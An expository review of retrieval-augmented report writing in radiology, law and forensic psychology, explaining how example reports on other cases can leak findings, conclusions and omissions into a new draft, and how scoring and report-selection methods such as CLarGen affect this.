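# Retrieval-Augmented Report Writing in High-Stakes Fields: Case Evidence and Example Reports

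## What a report-writing system retrieves

Report-writing systems use language models to draft documents that experts have traditionally written, such as radiology reports, court judgments and forensic evaluations. Doctors and judges act on these documents, so a mistake can deprive a patient of the right treatment or a defendant of their liberty. Such a system often looks up existing text and gives it to the model along with the task, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The text may come from the case at hand, from a textbook or statute, or from a finished report on another person. These sources support different kinds of statement, and system builders do not always distinguish between them.

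### From query to draft

A RAG system starts with a collection of documents, usually cut into passages. An encoder, a neural network that represents text or images as numbers, turns each passage into an embedding, which is a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar content, so "clot in a lung artery" and "pulmonary embolism" should get similar vectors although they share no words. The system stores the vectors in an index.

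When a new task arrives, an encoder turns the query into a vector too, and the system measures how near it lies to the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system ranks the passages by this number, keeps the best k of them (the "top k", often between three and ten) and pastes their text into the prompt. The model then writes with that text in view.

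The query can be a statement of facts or an image, as well as a question. *PerFact* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated reports on brain MRI scans. It first ran separate image-analysis models over the whole scan and converted their output into one sentence of facts, such as the side, lobe and volume of a lesion. It then used the embedding of that sentence as the query to retrieve the most similar reports on earlier patients from the same disease family. Other systems use the image itself as the query, with an encoder that places images and sentences in a shared space.

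The ranking shows only that two vectors are close together. No step in this basic pipeline checks whether a retrieved sentence is true of the present case.

In an invented example, a patient has a chest CT with contrast dye. The dye leaves a gap, called a filling defect, in one small lung artery where there is a clot (a pulmonary embolism). The scan shows no effusion (fluid around the lung) and no nodule. The hospital's archive has four finished reports on other patients. Reports A, B and C are negative for embolism, and report D is positive. If k is 3 and the search ranks A, B and C highest, the model will be given three reports that are negative for embolism before it drafts the report for a patient who has one.

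### Case evidence, exemplars and reference knowledge

Case evidence means the records, images, measurements and testimony that belong to the case. For this patient, it includes the scan, the blood results, earlier records and the patient's account of the symptoms. Only case evidence can support the statement that this patient has a clot. A system may well use retrieval to search case evidence too, since a legal or medical file can run to thousands of pages.

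Reports A to D are exemplars, finished reports on other cases that the model is shown as examples. The archive that holds them is the exemplar corpus. The model can learn the order of sections, the customary phrasing and the expected level of detail from an exemplar. It can also learn that radiologists reporting this type of scan comment on effusions and nodules even when they find none. But an exemplar cannot support any claim about the new patient. Report D describes a clot in a different patient. The new patient also has a clot, so a sentence copied from D could give the right diagnosis by chance and still name the wrong lung.

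Exemplars can legitimately guide a little more than a report's form. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that helps clinicians write up rare diseases, proposes searching similar cases for possible diagnoses for the clinician to consider, while keeping the report itself tied to the observed patient. In the CT case, report D might prompt a second look at the small arteries, but any finding would have to come from the scan itself.

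Reference knowledge is general material that applies to many cases, such as guidelines, statutes and textbooks. It helps a system interpret findings. *templar* (2026) describes a system that builds templates for radiology reports and searches PubMed, Europe PMC and Google for notes on the template's fields, taking up to eight records from each. For a numerical field, the note gives the units, the normal range and the threshold for abnormality. A model can use such a note to justify calling an artery enlarged, but the artery's measurement has to come from the patient.

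Much of the literature blurs these categories. *MARCH* (2026) describes a chest CT system that joins the reports of three similar patients into a block of "retrieved evidence", which a second agent uses to validate the findings in the first draft. *EviAgent* (2026) stores past patients' chest X-ray reports in "knowledge bases", with fifty image-report samples for each of fourteen conditions. In both systems the retrieved text is a set of exemplars. The labels matter because developers tend to describe their output as grounded, which only means that each statement depends on an identified source. If that source is another patient's report, the statement is about that other patient.

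Sun and colleagues measured the effect of each source separately, holding the model and test cases fixed and changing only the text in the prompt. With images alone, their fine-tuned model scored 0.644 on a finding-level measure that runs from 0 to 1. Adding retrieved reference knowledge barely changed the score, which was 0.639. Retrieved reports on other patients raised it to 0.718, and facts computed from the patient's own scan raised it to 0.775. They conclude that prior reports supply the form of a report rather than its content. That distinction is probably a little too sharp, because their search used the patient's own facts as the query and stayed within the patient's disease family, so the choice of reports already carried information about the case.

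An exemplar that does not match the case creates a risk of carry-over, which is a statement, conclusion or omission that enters the draft from the exemplar and not from the case evidence. Carry-over can be word for word. In a 100-case pilot with an older general-purpose model, *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) found eight-word runs copied from other patients' reports in 95% of drafts.

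### Where the practice came from

The name and the standard pipeline go back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model that could answer factual questions without having to store every fact in its own parameters. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, embedded each one, and joined the retrieved passages to the question before a 400-million-parameter model wrote the answer. In one version the probability of an output y for an input x was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

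p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z).

For each passage, the retrieval model multiplies the weight the retriever gives that passage by the likelihood of the output once the model has read it. Human judges compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions and found the retrieval model's question more factual in 42.7% of cases and the plain model's in 7.1%.

Lewis and colleagues retrieved reference knowledge. A Wikipedia passage about Hemingway is equally true for any question about him, so copying from it is usually harmless and often the whole point. But a sentence from one patient's report may not be true of another patient. Report-writing systems apply nearly the same pipeline to case reports, where the original reason for trusting its output no longer holds.

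A separate line of work retrieved finished texts to use as templates. Cao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Retrieve, Rerank and Rewrite*, searched for existing summaries of other documents, ranked the candidates and used them as "soft templates" for a new summary. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *How to Write Summaries with Patterns?*, applied this approach to court judgments, whose phrasing is highly repetitive. They assembled 2,003,390 judgments. For each new case description, their system retrieved an earlier case with its judgment, called the prototype, and learned to reuse the judgment's pattern while drawing the facts from the new case.

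Gao and colleagues recognized that a model that learns from a prototype may also copy its irrelevant facts. They therefore added a fact checker to the training, which rewarded a generated judgment for matching the new case description and penalized it for matching the prototype's. According to *RetrievalSum* (2021), relying on a single automatically retrieved exemplar lets errors accumulate, so its framework supplies several and the model learns which to follow. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) list two distinct uses of retrieval: finding an example summary to serve as a template, and finding supporting documents for factual accuracy.

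*Retrieval Augmented Chest X-Ray Report Generation using OpenAI GPT models* (Ranjit, Ganapathy and colleagues, 2023) combined the two lines of work in radiology. Its search corpus came from 374,139 radiology reports. An encoder turned a new patient's X-ray into a vector, and the system retrieved up to three of the nearest sentences, or whole reports, from that corpus. A GPT model then wrote the impression, the short summary that closes a radiology report. The model was not given the X-ray, only the retrieved text about other patients, which the prompt for the two chat models described as "findings from the radiology image".

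Ranjit and colleagues compared the result with a system that returned only the retrieved sentences. With three sentences and GPT-4, a measure of similarity in meaning to the radiologist's own impression rose from 0.2276 to 0.2865. A clinical similarity score, based on fourteen chest conditions, rose from 0.3787 to 0.4026. Overlap in clinical entities, such as diseases and body parts, fell from 0.1347 to 0.1274. Ranjit and colleagues reasoned that entity overlap could not exceed the baseline unless the model was inventing entities. But a model could also raise that score without inventing anything, by leaving out retrieved findings that are false of the patient, although this model had no way to tell which findings those were.

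Their test for hallucination has the same weakness. They compared each impression with the retrieved sentences, found an average similarity of 0.8466, and took this as a good sign that the model was not making things up. A radiologist who reviewed 40 cases also noted no hallucination, meaning that the findings stayed within the retrieved ones, though the review had a separate category for false findings. In one of their examples, the radiologist's impression describes a mildly enlarged heart and mild fluid in the lung tissue but does not mention a pleural effusion. The GPT-4 draft includes a small right pleural effusion, which counts as grounded under their test because a retrieved sentence mentions it.

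### Why expert reports keep data, inference and opinion apart

Forensic psychologists have argued for years about a similar problem in reports written by people. A court may, for example, ask a psychologist whether a defendant is competent to stand trial. *Specialized Topics in Ethical Forensic Practice, Part 1* (Kukor, Stankowski and Rivera, 2015) describes the traditional report, which took its structure from clinical assessments. The report lists procedures and sources, then covers the person's social, medical and legal history and mental status, and gives the legal question and the opinion at the end. Readers have to search the report for the basis of the opinion.

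In *The Relevancy-Focused Report*, Kukor, Otto and Veltri (2024) object that such formats implicitly encourage writers to include irrelevant data and to leave out data that don't fit their opinion. They say the formats also discourage writers from separating case data from inferences and reasoning. They propose a relevancy-focused format, which organizes the report by findings instead of procedures. An earlier restructured format from Kukor's group put the conclusion first and the evidence for it directly underneath, and a prosecutor likened it to a legal brief.

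A writer who reports only relevant data can easily come to regard contrary data as irrelevant, and a reader who doubts the opinion no longer has the long history to search for such data. The 2015 presentation discusses this objection under the heading "The Biggest Threat". Its remedy is a rule that examiners must report data that do not support their opinion, but this relies heavily on the examiner's discipline.

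Whatever the layout, there is little dispute that a forensic report should show how its conclusions follow from the evidence. The American Psychology-Law Society's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology*, published in 2011 and in effect through the end of 2026, address this in the section *Professional and other public communications*. They ask practitioners to strive to distinguish observations, inferences and conclusions, and encourage them to identify the source of each piece of information behind an opinion. In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026), the psychiatrist Hudon applies the same standard to language models. Hudon writes that a report should show a logical path from data to conclusion, and warns that opaque AI assistance can weaken that path and that fluent prose can hide the absence of evidence.

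The CT case shows why separating data, inference and opinion suits retrieval well. The filling defect is data, the clot is an inference from it, and "acute pulmonary embolism" in the impression is the opinion. Suppose the model copies "no pulmonary embolism" from report A. The error would not stand out in flowing prose, but a layout that requires data under each opinion forces the writer to list a finding from this patient's scan. The only finding available is a filling defect, which contradicts the copied opinion.

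### Two ways to score a draft

Developers mostly test these systems by comparing drafts with a report that a human expert wrote on the same case. A text-overlap score measures how many words and phrases the two share. The best-known are ROUGE, which in its basic form asks how much of the human text reappears in the draft, and BLEU, which asks how much of the draft appears in the human text. Suppose the radiologist wrote, in 13 words, "There is a pulmonary embolism. There is no effusion. There is no nodule." The model's draft reads "There is no pulmonary embolism. There is no effusion. There is no nodule." Counting single words:

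Words of the human report that reappear in the draft: 12 of 13.  
Text-overlap score: 12 / 13 = 0.92.

The one word that differs reverses the diagnosis. Mayfield and colleagues therefore list poor robustness to hallucination among ROUGE's main faults as a measure for reports.

Finding-level F1 ignores wording and compares findings. Precision is the share of the draft's stated findings that are true, and recall is the share of the true findings that the draft states. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In practice "true" means "present in the human report", so the score inherits that report's mistakes. Take a second draft, which correctly reports the embolism but adds an effusion that is not there:

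Precision is 1 / 2 = 0.5 and recall is 1 / 1 = 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

The draft that reports no embolism states no positive findings, so its recall is 0 and its F1 counts as 0. But if the second draft reads "There is a pulmonary embolism. There is an effusion. There is no nodule", both drafts have the same text-overlap score, 12 / 13.

F1 can mislead too, because it depends on the software that extracts the findings. Idoko and colleagues used CheXbert, a program that sorts the text of a chest X-ray report into fourteen conditions and recognizes negation. An extractor that only looked for the word "embolism" would give the dangerous draft full credit for that finding. F1 on a fixed list of conditions also misses errors such as a wrong date or an invented catheter, so some evaluators use claim-level checks, which test every statement against the case evidence.

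Retrieval makes the choice of score more important. In Gao and colleagues' court data, the retrieved prototype judgment and the correct judgment shared 80.66% of their words. A system could therefore do well on word overlap by copying the retrieved judgment without deciding anything about the new defendant.

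## How example reports put facts and conclusions into a new report

A draft can copy a diagnosis or a line of reasoning from an example report, as well as wording. It can also leave out a finding because the example's writer had nothing to report there. All of these can happen in the invented CT case, where the patient has a clot in one small lung artery but the search has supplied reports A, B and C, on three patients who had no clot.

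### Four forms of carry-over

Suppose report A mentions a central line, a tube that runs through a large vein towards the heart. The new patient has no such tube, but the draft describes one and gives the position of its tip. Borrowed facts like this are often oddly specific (a device, a date, an old operation), and a reader won't find them in the new patient's scan or records. The chest X-ray pilot by Idoko and colleagues produced real examples, including "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT" and "right breast is absent", both of which came from other patients' reports. The longest copied runs had a median length of 17 words, and one reached 70.

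Reports A, B and C all end with "No pulmonary embolism", and the draft may copy that conclusion. A reader can sometimes spot the error from the draft alone, because the findings section describes a filling defect, which is a sign of a clot and contradicts the conclusion. But if the model also leaves out the filling defect, the draft is consistent, and only someone who opens the scan will see that it is wrong. In a system that drafts court judgments, the equivalent would be an outcome copied from another defendant's case.

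The third form, borrowed argument or tone, is harder to spot. In one hypothetical case, the patient in report B moved during the scan, and the radiologist attributed a small filling defect, a gap in the contrast dye, to breathing. The new patient lay still. The draft describes the new patient's filling defect correctly but copies report B's explanation that breathing motion caused it. A reader can spot this error when the draft gives a reason that depends on a circumstance missing from the case file.

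Tone can carry over in the same way. Report C might say that an excellent scan "confidently excludes" a clot. If the draft repeats the phrase for a patient whose images are faint because the dye arrived late, it conveys more certainty than the images justify. An expert tone may also make a model less critical of what it reads. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes an experiment in which models accepted harmful medical fabrications more readily when they were written in authoritative clinical prose. Most styles of fallacious argument made the models less vulnerable. The experiment used false claims, whereas an example report is usually true of its own patient, but finished expert reports are nearly always written in that authoritative style.

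The fourth form is the borrowed omission. A radiologist who finds a clot in the lungs would normally comment on whether the right side of the heart is under strain. Reports A, B and C don't include this comment because their patients had no clot. A draft modelled on them may leave it out too, even if it reports the new patient's clot correctly. A reader will notice the omission only if they already know what a report on a clot should cover, and a claim-level check that tests only the statements in the draft will miss it. Omissions can also build up across many drafts until the drafts all resemble the same stock report, a problem known as template collapse.

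Idoko and colleagues estimated how often a draft overlaps with an example report by coincidence. They counted a draft as affected if it contained a finding that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's own. To measure chance overlap, they compared drafts the model had written from the image alone with the reports it would have received, and 18% matched. The rate was 76% when the prompt included the retrieved reports and 98% when it included deliberately mismatched ones.

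These figures cover only fourteen chest conditions, so they don't count borrowed arguments or copied surgical histories. They also come from one older model that missed most findings regardless of its prompt. Copying sometimes helped, too. In 55 of the 100 cases, retrieval recovered a true finding that the image-only draft had missed.

### Why a model copies what it is shown

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. Ordinary text often repeats itself, so models learn during training to use earlier text to predict what comes next. One component that does this, the induction head, finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of the token that followed it there.

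In the CT case, the draft has reached the heading "Impression:". In reports A, B and C, the word after that heading is "No", so an induction head will push the model towards "No" regardless of which patients those reports describe. Other parts of the model may push towards the correct answer, for instance because the prompt also mentions a filling defect, and the draft depends on the balance between these influences.

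Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words and concepts instead of single tokens. The two kinds work independently. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Blocking long copied runs may therefore not stop carry-over. The draft could still describe report A's central line in different words, and a search for shared eight-word runs would miss it.

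Suppressing a model's copying mechanism doesn't necessarily make it better at writing something new, either. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested language models on combinations that appeared in the prompt and on others that were left out. Silencing selected attention heads cut accuracy on the shown combinations from 0.66 to 0.26 in one setting and from 0.81 to 0.56 in another. The rate of exact answers on the held-back combinations rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 and from 0.05 to 0.11. A report on a new patient also combines familiar parts, such as an artery, a side and a size, in a new way, but the experiment was far simpler than a radiology report.

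Users often want a model to copy, for example when it has to quote a lab value from the patient's record. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes small research models trained to copy from their context more easily, and warns that they may also reproduce sensitive content from their inputs more faithfully. Such a model would probably transcribe the case file better but have more trouble ignoring an example report.

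Longer drafts seem to leak more of the prompt. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote jokes, stories and essays with a secret in the prompt that they were told to keep out of the text. The researchers then tested whether the secret could be detected, where guessing would score 50%. It was undetectable in short jokes. In jokes of about 450 words, detection reached 72% for Claude Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek, about as high as in stories. Five-paragraph essays leaked less in most models, possibly because their rigid structure left less room for the secret to influence the theme. That is mildly encouraging for reports, which also have a fixed structure. But leakage rose for every model when the secret was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. These models were also told to hide the material, whereas a model given example reports is told to imitate them.

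Some evidence also links heavy copying to worse reasoning. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning repeated ten-token runs from a prompt of about 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 and six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, were less accurate when more of their reasoning repeated the prompt. Two Qwen models fell to 0% accuracy at the highest rates of repetition, mostly because they ran out of tokens before answering. This is a correlation, and hard problems may cause both the copying and the errors.

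The most similar exemplars may not be the best at teaching form, which is the usual reason given for using exemplars. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models had to imitate an author from five samples of that author's writing. When the samples were on the same topic as the target text, the score for matching the author fell from 96.39 to 91.95 on one collection and from 95.44 to 81.28 on a collection of Enron emails. A separate measure of style barely changed, so the evidence is mixed. One possible explanation is that same-topic samples show less of an author's range, so the model has less style to learn from and more content to reuse.

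### A prompt with no evidence about the patient

*LaB-RAG* (Song, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2024), an early chest X-ray system, shows the extreme case, in which the prompt contains only example reports and instructions. The system used Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose language model that cannot see images. For each new X-ray, it found the five most similar X-rays in an archive and pasted their reports into the prompt. In this version, which the paper calls "Naive", the instructions tell the model that its report "must be based on the information in the context" and must mimic the style of the reports there.

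The context is five reports on other patients, so a model that follows the instruction perfectly will produce only facts and conclusions carried over from them. The current patient influences the draft only through the search, which selects the five reports.

Drafts of the findings section that drew on example reports reached a finding-level F1 of 0.409 on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. CheXagent, a model trained to read chest X-rays directly, scored only slightly higher in the same study, at 0.412. People with similar X-rays often have similar conditions, so findings copied from a similar case will sometimes be right. But they are still guesses about the new patient, and the reader of the draft has no way to tell which ones are wrong.

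Song and colleagues then gave the system some case evidence by training simple classifiers to predict fourteen conditions from the new X-ray. They used the predicted labels to filter out any retrieved report whose labels did not match exactly, and they also listed the labels of each example report and of the new patient in the prompt. The filter alone raised F1 to 0.504, the labels in the prompt alone raised it to 0.497, and the two together raised it to 0.524. In a further test, they replaced the predictions with labels taken from the radiologist's own report on the X-ray.

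| What the system used | Finding-level F1 | Text overlap (ROUGE-L) | Overlap in clinical entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five similar reports | 0.409 | 0.201 | 0.183 |
| Similar reports and predicted labels | 0.524 | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| Similar reports and labels from the radiologist's report | 0.942 | 0.226 | 0.219 |

No real system could match the score in the last row, because its labels come from the answer key. CheXbert both extracted those labels and graded the drafts. When a different program extracted the labels, F1 fell to 0.741. That is still far above 0.524, which suggests that the model could write up most findings when the prompt listed them. The exemplar-only prompt lacked evidence about the patient, and more reports on other people would not have supplied it. Raising the number of exemplars from three to ten left the full system's F1 at about 0.52.

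Predicted labels helped less consistently on CheXpert Plus, a collection from Stanford. F1 rose from 0.441 to 0.505 for the impression section but fell from 0.459 to 0.451 for the findings section. The findings test had only 61 reports, so the drop may well be noise.

Text overlap hardly moved while F1 rose by more than a quarter, so a developer who tracked only ROUGE would have missed the improvement. The near-flat entity score points to a different problem, which is that labels such as "support devices" show the model that the patient has a device, but not which one. In an example from Song and colleagues, the radiologist described a PICC, a thin line that enters through the arm, with its tip in the upper part of the large vein above the heart. The draft instead described a neck catheter with its tip in the lower part of that vein. Both count as support devices, so the draft received a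 perfect F1 of 1.0. The model had never seen the X-ray, so it must have taken the neck catheter from an exemplar or made it up.

### Citations that lead to other patients

Some developers try to solve the problem with citations. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that retrieves earlier chest X-rays, turns their impressions into short snippets and uses them to draft a new impression, which must cite the snippets. In the paper's example, the draft reads "Mild bibasilar atelectasis" (partial collapse at the base of both lungs) and cites Case 1 and Case 2, two other patients with that condition.

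Samanta calls these drafts grounded, but in the CT example the same method could produce a draft that reads "No pulmonary embolism", with genuine citations to reports A, B and C, for a patient who has a clot.

The paper's safety figures don't measure this. Average citation coverage, the fraction of expected case markers that appear in the draft, was 0.867. The CT draft above would score a perfect 1.0. The system also refuses to write when the best match falls below a similarity threshold. On the internal test set it never refused, and the best match had an average similarity of 0.980, which Samanta counts as strong safety performance. It did refuse a photograph that was not a chest X-ray. That check is useful against the wrong kind of file, but a chest X-ray with a different diagnosis can still look very similar. Samanta acknowledges that no radiologist formally reviewed the drafts and that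 citation coverage is an imperfect stand-in for factual correctness.

The headline search result is Recall@5, the share of queries for which at least one of the top five cases has a positive finding in common with the query. It was 0.633 with images alone. When Samanta averaged each image's vector with the vector of its report impression, Recall@5 rose to 0.956, and to 0.975 at the best setting. These higher scores depend on having an impression, but a new patient doesn't have one yet, because the system is supposed to write it.

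The paper almost certainly included the impression from each query's own report in this test. It says that the deployed version searches with the image alone, to avoid a mismatch between the query and the combined vectors, and that the combined vectors were kept for offline evaluation. A query that matched the combined vectors would have to contain its own report text. The 0.956 result therefore comes from a search whose query already contained the radiologist's answer, so 0.633 is the better guide to how the deployed system would perform.

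Duplicate reports may have inflated the higher figure further. The data set has 2,696 image–impression pairs from a sample of 2,000 studies, so at least 696 pairs repeat a report already in the set. Two images from one study would have identical text vectors. The paper describes no step that stops a query from retrieving another image of the same patient.

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) of the medical AI company Lunit studied the same confusion in questions about drugs. They define deceptive grounding as presenting clinical evidence about drug Y as if it were about drug X. Because the evidence is real and the citation is correct, the answer passes the usual checks for hallucination and faithfulness. In *Position*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) had already warned that retrieval can mislead patients even when the content is literally accurate.

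Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark they built to vary several conditions in combination. Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87%, depending on the model. Medical and biomedical fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 86.7%. These are worst-case figures; in a deployed system, the researchers found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of answers across 740 drug–disease pairs, and in 13.6% for recently approved drugs.

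When the researchers also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattribution disappeared, but all the remaining failures were confabulation, in which the models made up support. Deleting the facts from an example report may cause the same problem if the model has no case evidence to use instead.

A check on whether the cited evidence applied to the right drug caught 98.7% of the deceptive answers, with a precision of 97.0%. According to the paper, no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. The benchmark did not cover patient reports, so these rates don't transfer directly to them. Report writing is harder in one respect, because example reports are about other patients by design, whereas a document about the wrong drug is a search error. Every cited sentence in Samanta's drafts would therefore fail a check on whether its citation concerned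 the right patient.

### Whether cleaner examples help

Example reports can also teach a model to add unsupported details. Doctors often include details in a summary that aren't in the notes, because they remember the patient or spoke to a colleague. A model that reads both the notes and the summary may do the same.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested how examples affect plain-language summaries for patients leaving hospital. Two medical students in their final training years compared 100 doctor-written summaries with a short account of each hospital stay and marked 286 statements or words that were wrong or that the account did not support. The researchers then removed or replaced the marked parts to make a cleaned version of each summary. GPT-4 was given five random examples, either original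 or cleaned, and wrote summaries for 20 new patients.

GPT-4 made an average of 0.70 errors per summary with the original examples and 0.40 with the cleaned ones. Across the 20 summaries, that is 14 errors against 8, a difference Hegselmann and colleagues call "only marginal". Another reason for caution is that the two students often disagreed about what counted as an error before settling on a joint list. The effect was larger for Llama 2, which the researchers fine-tuned on all 100 examples. Its errors fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

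When GPT-4 wrote summaries without examples, it made 0.45 errors per summary, about the same as with the cleaned examples, and missed slightly fewer key facts. So cleaning removed the harm that the original examples seemed to cause, but there is little sign that the cleaned examples made summaries more accurate than those written without examples.

Two studies from late 2026 help show the limits of cleaning example reports. Idoko and colleagues found that models copied mentions of catheters and past operations from other patients' reports. Hegselmann's method would not have removed these details, because it deletes only statements that the example report's own case does not support. It would keep the central line in Report A, for example, because patient A's case supports it.

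*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examined how AI-written notes in a patient's record affect another model's later summary of it. The prompt told the second model to write only what the notes supported and set no target length. At the highest of three levels of AI-written text, summaries contained about five more claims than in the human-written comparison, and their length grew by roughly 16 to 17 percentage points relative to the reference. The share of contradicted claims changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. These notes were case evidence, not exemplars, because they came from the patient's own record. If exemplars have a similar effect, a wordy example could produce a wordy draft even if every fact in it were correct, and someone would have to check the extra claims.

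## Choosing examples by similarity or by findings

An example report can be accurate about its own patient and still be the wrong one to show for a new patient. Many systems rank archived reports by embedding similarity. Others first run a detector on the scan to estimate how likely each condition on a fixed list is, then look for reports whose findings agree with those estimates. In the invented CT case, a search by embeddings returned reports A, B and C, all negative for embolism. A search by findings would have returned report D if the detector had picked up the clot.

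### What an embedding search picks up

An embedding search tends to match chest scans that look alike overall, even if only one shows a clot in a small artery. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, traced this to the embeddings. They examined CT-CLIP, an encoder trained to match chest CT scans with their reports, which turns each scan into 512 numbers. About 90% of the variation between scans lay along only 2 of the 512 directions. For a similar encoder tested on everyday photographs, the same share was spread across 243 directions.

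The embeddings did contain information about findings, mostly in the weaker directions. Liang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on parts of each embedding and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a scan with the finding above one without it (0.5 is chance). The two dominant directions gave an average AUC of 0.552, and the weaker half of the directions gave 0.746. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the dominant directions, so it captures little of the information that a trained classifier can use.

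They also checked how well the ten nearest scans matched each query scan, using a second encoder that represents each organ separately. They scored each pair of scans by dividing the number of findings the two shared by the number that either had. The average for lung findings was 0.351. An ideal choice from the same archive would have scored 0.992, so the search missed suitable reports. The average for heart findings was higher, at 0.825, largely because there were only two findings to match. Searching with the radiologist's paragraph on the lungs raised the lung score to 0.563, but that paragraph hasn't been written yet for a new patient.

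A poor match can also lead to a report describing disease that the patient doesn't have. In the chest X-ray pilot by Idoko and colleagues, a search of 400 studies matched 24 of 28 patients with normal X-rays to an abnormal report. They expect the problem to be worst at hospitals with small archives, where a suitable match is less likely to exist.

### Template collapse

Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of selection by findings in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* They coined the term "template collapse" and diagnosed the problem in models fine-tuned to write reports directly from chest CT scans. The reports were fluent but repetitive and left out details specific to the patient. These models retrieved no examples, so template collapse is not itself a form of carry-over.

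One of the models, CT-CHAT, wrote the same report describing a normal chest for 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%). The most common report by a radiologist appeared 13 times (0.8%). The models did worst on rare findings. Fluid around the heart was present in 112 scans, and two of the four models tested never mentioned it.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suggest that the training method is the cause. The models learn by predicting the next word of real reports, and most findings are absent from most scans. When the signal from the image is weak, the stock sentence for a normal chest is therefore usually the safest guess. It also scores well on measures of wording such as ROUGE-L. CT-CHAT scored 0.382 on ROUGE-L, but its finding-level F1, averaged over 18 findings, was only 0.189.

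### How CLarGen selects reports

Their alternative, CLarGen, separates finding abnormalities from writing about them. A detector first estimates the probability of each of the 18 findings from the encoder's output. The system then selects five reports from an archive, excluding any on the same patient. Finally, MedGemma-27B, a medical language model that the researchers did not train further, writes the report using the detected findings, the five selected reports and basic details such as age and sex. It does not receive the scan.

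The selection stage scores each stored report by how well its findings agree with the detector's estimates. Let p be the list of probabilities for the new patient, and let y be the list of findings in a stored report, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

findings agreement = (p · y) / Σp − ((1 − p) · y) / Σ(1 − p).

The first part adds points to a report for findings that the new patient probably has, and the second subtracts points for findings that the patient probably doesn't have.

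Suppose the detector gives the patient in the CT case a probability of 0.9 for embolism, 0.2 for effusion and 0.1 for a nodule. These add up to 1.2, and the probabilities of absence (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9) add up to 1.8. Report D has an embolism and nothing else, so its score is

0.9 / 1.2 − 0.1 / 1.8 = 0.75 − 0.056 = 0.694.

Reports A, B and C have none of the three findings, so each scores 0. CLarGen then averages this score with the cosine similarity between the new scan's embedding and the stored report's. If the similarity is 0.90 for report A and 0.80 for report D, the combined scores are

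Report A: (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45  
Report D: (0.80 + 0.694) / 2 = 0.747.

Report D wins although report A is nearer.

A patient with several conditions needs examples that cover all of them, but the five highest-scoring reports might all describe the same one. CLarGen therefore picks reports one at a time and gives a bonus to those that cover a finding the earlier picks don't. It divides a total bonus of 1 among the findings with a probability of at least 0.5, in proportion to their probabilities. If the patient's effusion had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the bonus would be 0.6 for embolism and 0.4 for effusion. Once the system had chosen report D, the embolism bonus would be gone, and a report describing an effusion would have a 0.4 advantage in the next round.

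The agreement formula can favor a report with a finding even when the patient is healthy. Suppose the detector gives a patient with no clot 0.2 for embolism and 0.1 each for effusion and nodule. Report D scores 0.2 / 0.4 − 0.8 / 2.6 = 0.192, above the 0 for a clean report. With the same embedding similarities as before, its combined score is 0.496 against 0.45 for report A, so the system would choose a report on an embolism for someone who probably doesn't have one. This happens because each half of the formula divides by its own total, so only the relative size of the probabilities matters. A report with one finding will have a higher agreement score than a clean report whenever that finding's probability is above the average for the patient's possible findings, even if all of them are unlikely.

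### What the examples contributed

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues ran several ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. They compared three ways of choosing reports, then varied what the language model received.

| Setting | Text overlap (ROUGE-L) | Finding-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports chosen by image similarity | 0.330 | 0.393 |
| Reports chosen by image–text similarity | 0.347 | 0.446 |
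| Reports chosen by CLarGen's combined score | 0.298 | 0.486 |
| Detected findings only | 0.120 | 0.408 |
| Exemplars only | 0.324 | 0.417 |
| Detected findings and exemplars | 0.310 | 0.497 |

Selection by findings had the highest F1 and the lowest text overlap of the three methods. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the many generic normal reports in the test set, which are less similar to CLarGen's more specific drafts.

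CLarGen's F1 gain of 0.040 over image–text similarity is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.012, but the choice of exemplars may not explain all of it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the language model also received the detected findings in the two similarity tests. If it didn't, the gain could have come from the findings as well as the exemplars. It would then be fairer to compare the exemplars alone, and CLarGen's scored 0.417, lower than the 0.446 for image–text similarity.

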